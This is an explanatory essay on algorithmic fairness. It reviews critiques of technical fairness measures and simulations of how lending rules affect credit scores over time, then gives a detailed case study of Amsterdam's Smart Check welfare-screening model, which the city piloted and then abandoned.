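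Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, give the fullest defence of formal work against the criticism that it leaves out the social context. One of them, Jon Kleinberg, helped prove the impossibility theorem for risk scores. They reject the idea that technology alone can cure injustice, but they describe four ways computing research can support broader reform, each with its own danger.

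| Role | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a problem | Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis worked worse for women and people with darker skin | A measure can become a target, as the 80% rule has for some employers |
| Making people define their aims | Officials have to say which outcome counts as "high risk" | Aims that are hard to quantify may disappear |
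| Showing what technology can't do | Experts told the US immigration agency that no algorithm could reliably identify future "positively contributing" members of society | People may improve a tool that they ought to abandon |
| Drawing attention to an old problem | Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* used software to get people to read about poverty | The attention may stay on the software |

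Defining an aim precisely can reveal a disagreement that vague language hides. Suppose a city can give one more household a subsidy, which would cut one household's risk of eviction from 50% to 10% or another's from 90% to 80%. If the city wants as few evictions as possible, it should help the first household, but if it wants to protect the household at greatest risk, it should help the second. Abebe and colleagues describe research on income shocks in which two reasonable aims of this kind could rank households in opposite orders.

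Defenders of technical definitions also value the impossibility theorem for showing a limit that applies to human judgement as well as software. A court that replaces its risk scores with judges' own estimates still faces the conflict between measures, but the conflict is harder to see. The theorem doesn't settle which disparity is worse, but without it both sides of the COMPAS dispute might still expect to find an algorithm that satisfied everyone.

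Critics who point out a technology's flaws risk prompting fixes that leave more basic objections unanswered, and this risk deserves more of their attention. If people object to police facial recognition only because it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, a company can respond by making it equally accurate for everyone. That doesn't address objections to the surveillance itself, and people who hold those objections may consider a more accurate system worse.

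### Following people after the decision

Formal work can also include what happens later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules help a disadvantaged group once its members have received loans. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. For someone with score x, the expected change from getting a loan is

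change(x) = gain × chance of repaying − penalty × chance of defaulting

The average change in a group's scores is the change for borrowers at each score, multiplied by the share of the group with that score and by those people's chance of getting a loan, then added up across all scores. People who are refused a loan keep the same score.

Their simulation used a gain of 75 points and a penalty of 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. With the same figures, the lender's options have very different effects on group B:

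| Policy | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier, which satisfies equal opportunity | 160 | 40 | +6.0 |
| Equalized odds, raising B's false positive rate to 20% | 160 | 160 | −12.0 |
| Statistical parity, approving 500 people in B | 175 | 325 | −35.6 |

Liu and colleagues ran the model on the American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and simply maximizing profit did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three policies did any harm.

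"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that statistical parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average credit score, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. Maximizing profit can't lower a group's average score if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Equal opportunity can make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. But fairness rules help in more cases when the bank underestimates how well that group repays, which is a common reason for wanting such rules.

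Liu and colleagues suggest that an institution that can predict these effects should choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit. For the lender, that is the current policy, because the people it refuses in B have a 5% chance of repaying, far below two-thirds.

This work shows that researchers can look beyond a model's outputs, but it still leaves out a good deal. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that the simulation uses the credit score as a stand-in for financial well-being. A loan might pay for a car that someone needs to get to work, and a refusal might send them to a more expensive lender, but the model includes neither effect. It also follows people for only one round, and the gain and penalty are assumptions. A bank can use the simulation to see how a fairness rule might backfire, but not how often that happens to real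 borrowers.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, start with lending policies that each represent a reasonable trade-off on past data, where more fairness always leaves the lender worse off. They then evaluate each policy on the population it would create. On that population, a fairer policy can be better for both the lender and the applicants.

This is because lending to people slightly riskier than the break-even point, where a loan makes neither a profit nor a loss on average, costs the lender almost nothing today. If the loan improves their prospects, the lender gains when they apply again. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong emphasis on fairness is therefore worthwhile if two conditions hold. Disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point must cost the lender less after a loan than after a refusal, and the fairness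 rule must aim to help the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. A rule that equalizes the groups may instead cut approvals in the better-off group, so the gains from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh the losses from those cuts.

The result doesn't justify statistical parity for the lender, since B's remaining applicants are far from the break-even point. Measuring success by accuracy can also mislead the lender. If failed loans ruin some people's credit, it becomes easier to predict that they would default again, so the classifier's accuracy improves even though the borrowers are worse off.

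### Changing what surrounds the decision

Some critics want more than a wider evaluation. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) distinguishes "formal" fairness, which compares how people fare in a single decision, from "substantive" fairness, which also takes into account why the groups differ and how the decision affects people.

Green's main example is a risk score that never makes a mistake, and so satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so a court that detained everyone such a score flagged would jail those shares of each group. Green argues that the court would appear perfectly fair while punishing Black communities for conditions that discrimination had created.

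He proposes three steps:

1. Ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms that reduce the difference beforehand or the harm afterwards.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

If neither problem exists, he thinks ordinary fairness methods are appropriate. Pretrial reforms might include improving access to education and housing, which can reduce crime, and supporting high-risk defendants instead of jailing them. Algorithms could help to find people who need that support, or to clear old criminal records.

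The lender could also make defaults less damaging. Under equalized odds, B's average score fell by 12 points because each of 160 defaults lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. If a repayment plan limited the penalty to 30 points, the same loans would raise B's average by about 7 points. No fairness measure would change in this example, because the same people would get loans and the same people would default.

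Calling this an "escape" from the impossibility of fairness is a slight overstatement. Green doesn't dispute the theorem, and his reforms can make the choice of measure less important without removing the need to choose. Reducing the difference in base rates may take decades, and a lender with 2,000 applications has to answer them now.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, find a related mistake in how people justify fairness rules. In political philosophy, the ideal approach describes a just world and supports policies that bring the real world closer to it. Someone might reason that the lender would approve equal shares of A and B in a just world, so it should approve 300 more people in B. Fazelpour and Lipton object that such naive reasoning ignores how the injustice arose, who is responsible for correcting it and what the policy would do.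 If employers underpay people in B, the lender may not be the right institution to correct this, and 285 of the 300 extra borrowers would default.

The same argument can support fairness rules in some cases. If B's low repayment rate came from the lender's own harsh record-keeping, the answers to the three questions would be reasons to correct it, because the lender caused the problem and could fix it without making bad loans.

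Weinberg, in *Rethinking Fairness*, surveys critiques from fields including philosophy, law, anthropology and feminist studies, and sorts them into nine themes. Several overlap with the five traps: how researchers define fairness, how they formulate problems, what abstraction leaves out, and the neglect of long-term effects. The others concern power and consent more directly:

- the way fairness research uses racial categories
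- companies using fairness measures to avoid regulation
- the lack of public participation in design
- collecting data without consent or transparency
- "predatory inclusion", which brings marginalized people into a system that harms them

The lender could be guilty of predatory inclusion if it equalized approval rates by selling people in group B loans at ruinous interest. Each of these loans would make its approval rates look better, so an auditor would have to compare loan terms as well as the number of approvals.

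The critics disagree about how useful technical measures still are. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) accepts that a measure may be adequate in one state of the overall system but not in another. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, reports calls from humanities scholars for "ethical refusal", meaning that developers should ask whether to build some technologies at all.

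### Caton and Haas's third dilemma

Caton and Haas acknowledge this debate in their third dilemma, on the tension between fairness methods and their social, ethical and political setting. They write that researchers rarely ask where unfairness comes from and often assume that one idea of equality suits every situation. They also report the critics' view that technical efforts will fail without a better understanding of context and policy.

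Caton and Haas reply that "it is easy to criticize", and that the underlying difficulty is a shortage of realistic data. Researchers rely on convenient public datasets with little connection to any organization. Because companies can't simply hand over their records and researchers can't solve the problem alone, Caton and Haas want researchers to work with companies to study models in real use, and to involve policymakers, who have mostly been absent. They also recommend more work on technical standards, such as the IEEE engineering association's project on algorithmic bias.

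Better data would solve part of the problem. Researchers could use records of what loan officers do to measure the lender's decisions instead of the classifier's. They could also use data from each new court to check whether a tool still works there. But data can't settle whether a court should jail people for crimes they might commit, or whose idea of fairness it should adopt.

The survey's structure also limits how far it can answer the objection. Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing all assume that somebody will build a classifier. None of the 11 method areas covers training the loan officers, changing the terms of a loan or doing without a model. This scope is reasonable for a guide to technical methods, but a reader who used only the survey would find only technical remedies.

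Caton and Haas go beyond this set in places. They list ML Fairness Gym, Google's toolkit for simulating the long-run effects of decisions. They also suggest that collecting better data and delaying the model may often be better than repairing a discriminatory one. They doubt whether some fairness methods are ethical or practical in health care and criminal justice, where accuracy is critical.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

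Selbst and colleagues advise developers to work through the traps in reverse order. Developers should first ask whether a technical tool is appropriate, then whether it will change the situation in a predictable way. Next they should check that it leaves room for people to challenge decisions, that its assumptions match the setting where people will use it, and that the evaluation includes those who act on its output. Developers should publish the answers as limits on their claims. For a risk score, Selbst and colleagues also recommend a pilot study to find out whether judges follow the score.

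The advice is sensible. The paper supports it with reasoning and examples from the history of other technologies, but doesn't compare projects that followed it with projects that didn't. Developers may need pressure to start with five difficult questions about institutions, since many of the practitioners interviewed in 2025 used no formal fairness techniques.

The evidence is better for some of the reforms that critics favour. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites support programmes that improved defendants' well-being and lowered their risk of reoffending. Research he describes suggests that detention does little for safety in the long run, because it prevents some crime while people are in jail but makes them more likely to offend later, to a roughly equal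 extent. These findings support the reforms whether or not a court also uses a risk score.

Outside pressure has changed some systems too. Abebe and colleagues report that Microsoft and IBM said they had improved their facial analysis software after Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, and that several American cities banned police use of facial recognition. The immigration agency later abandoned its plan for an algorithm to judge visa applicants. In each case researchers supplied a measurement or a technical argument, but its effect can't be separated from that of the campaigns around it.

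The newest work on delayed effects is still theoretical or simulated. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their 2026 results on credit-score data, but like Liu and colleagues, they had to assume how loans affect scores. When they counted only the lender's gains and losses on loans it made, policies with a small emphasis on fairness did worse than fairer ones. The lender needed to emphasize fairness more to reach the better policies when repayments raised scores by more relative to how much defaults lowered them.

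A lender could collect better evidence at little cost by running a trial. It could record the classifier's recommendation, the officer's decision and the officer's reason, and follow a random sample of the recommendations regardless of the officer's view. The sample is needed because the lender can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is the problem of selective labels. After a few months, the lender could check what happened to the borrowers in the sample and learn whether officers had wanted to overturn more correct approvals in B than in A. Public bodies can also run pilots, as Amsterdam did before deciding whether to adopt its welfare screening model.

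## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a classifier for welfare applications. The city chose a fairness measure, reweighed the training data, asked welfare recipients for advice and ran a pilot before abandoning the model. Few public bodies have tried so many of the recommended methods on one system, or let outsiders examine the results so closely.

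### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

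The city also wanted to catch errors early, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The city's executive still thought algorithms could help. It argued in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's auditors, that a well-designed algorithm can be more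 objective than a caseworker and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check predicted whether an application was worth investigating, which is broader than predicting fraud because an honest paperwork mistake can also justify an investigation. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier welfare applications and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

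The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another carried out the investigation, and a third decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model by the journalism organization Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in these data. First, the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices. Second, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

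The second weakness can make scores far too high. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications need investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike. An application with a score of 0.56 then has only about a 9% chance of needing investigation.

### The first bias tests

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. As with COMPAS, the positive decision is the harmful one, so a false positive is an application that the model flagged but that didn't need investigating.

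| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. However, the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, was higher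 for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones.

The city's measure is practical because it can be calculated without knowing whether the unflagged applications contained errors. But it can hide a disparity among people who needed no investigation. The figures in the table imply that this group included 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all Dutch applicants and 15% of all non-Dutch applicants, it would have met the city's standard. Yet among those who needed no investigation, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The two measures differ less when few people in either group need investigating, which seems to be true of ordinary applicants.

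### Reweighing and its side effects

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. For example, it gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases involving people with a non-Western nationality and more to those involving people with a Western nationality. In tests, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal.

The city didn't try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and that the model's disadvantage for parents got worse. (The city later said that its own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.)

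Some fairness measures can improve together even when a model can't satisfy them all. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants, for example, would have narrowed the first three gaps in the table and probably widened only the fourth. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, with a reduction in one kind always increasing another.

In internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the register entry, it also treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

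### The live pilot

The city used the reweighed model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. This table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| Who or what did the flagging | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
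| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighed model, in tests | Almost equal for Western and non-Western | Men |
| Reweighed model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding the ones that needed attention.

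The city's own summary, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to that summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports supports its account with totals from the city. But the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results, and its figures for the reweighed model differed from those in its published bias report. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

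"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives the 22% figure without a margin of error or the number of women and men. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, for example, the gap would be 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.6, so chance could explain it. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of 4.1, just large enough to suggest a real difference. In either case, the pilot couldn't show that the model treated women and men equally.

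The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. That would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it, but a low threshold doesn't explain why the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The reweighing may have overcorrected if nationality was related to errors differently among new applicants than in the old investigations, but that wouldn't obviously explain the change for women. The city would have had to run the original and reweighed models on the same new applications to find out.

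The pilot shows that a good test result can guarantee little when the test cases differ from the people a model will be used on. It doesn't establish whether reweighing works in general.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. His condition was that the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it couldn't. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council backed his decision in April 2024.

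Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. But he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. More time would have brought more applications and smaller margins of error. The city still couldn't have been certain that the model didn't discriminate, but nobody can be certain of that about caseworkers either.

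Stopping the project can also be seen as a sign that the process worked, since the city had set out to learn whether the model was fair and effective and gave up when the answer was unsatisfactory. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The childcare benefits scandal, by comparison, involved six years of wrongful accusations. But Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, pointed out that the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to the people it was trying to reach.

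### What welfare recipients objected to

The city had heard a case for stopping long before the pilot. In autumn 2021 it presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project, for three main reasons:

- Inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory.
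- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other inputs, which answered part of the first objection. A better score on the fairness measure might have answered more of it. But even if the false positive shares had been equal, the city would still have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of problems. A more accurate model could have strengthened the case for this processing, though accuracy is different from equal treatment. The third objection concerned who had a say. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month in which officials had planned to start the pilot.

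Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. The city could have checked more combinations of characteristics, but the pilot was too small to measure many of them reliably. Dividing 1,600 applications evenly by gender, parenthood and Western or non-Western nationality gives eight groups of 200. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of a group that size, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

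De Zwart also questioned whether the city should judge people by data about others' past behaviour at all. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Selbst and colleagues call this problem solutionism, and no score on a fairness measure can resolve it. The city did avoid some of the other traps they describe, since it tested caseworkers as well as the model and planned for human review. But it had worked on Smart Check for about two years before asking the Participation Council whether the project should exist.

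Welfare recipients elsewhere have similar doubts. *Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Recipients were significantly more reluctant than other people to accept AI decisions about benefits, even if it meant a faster answer, and being able to appeal to a human made little difference. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked about AI that decides on benefits, whereas Smart Check only recommended investigations.

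### After the pilot

Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told reporters that going back was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always pointed this out. She didn't think this justified the model, and wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its distrust of recipients instead.

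The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who helped design it, has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The debate has continued nationally, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far quantitative methods match the legal test for discrimination.

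Smart Check was one model, piloted in one city for only a few months, so its failure doesn't show that every welfare screening model would fail. There are few similar cases to compare it with. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, finds that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively rare.

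In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink proposed adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would help the city learn more about its caseworkers by showing how many errors occur among people whom nobody suspects, which neither the old investigations nor the model's flags could show. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
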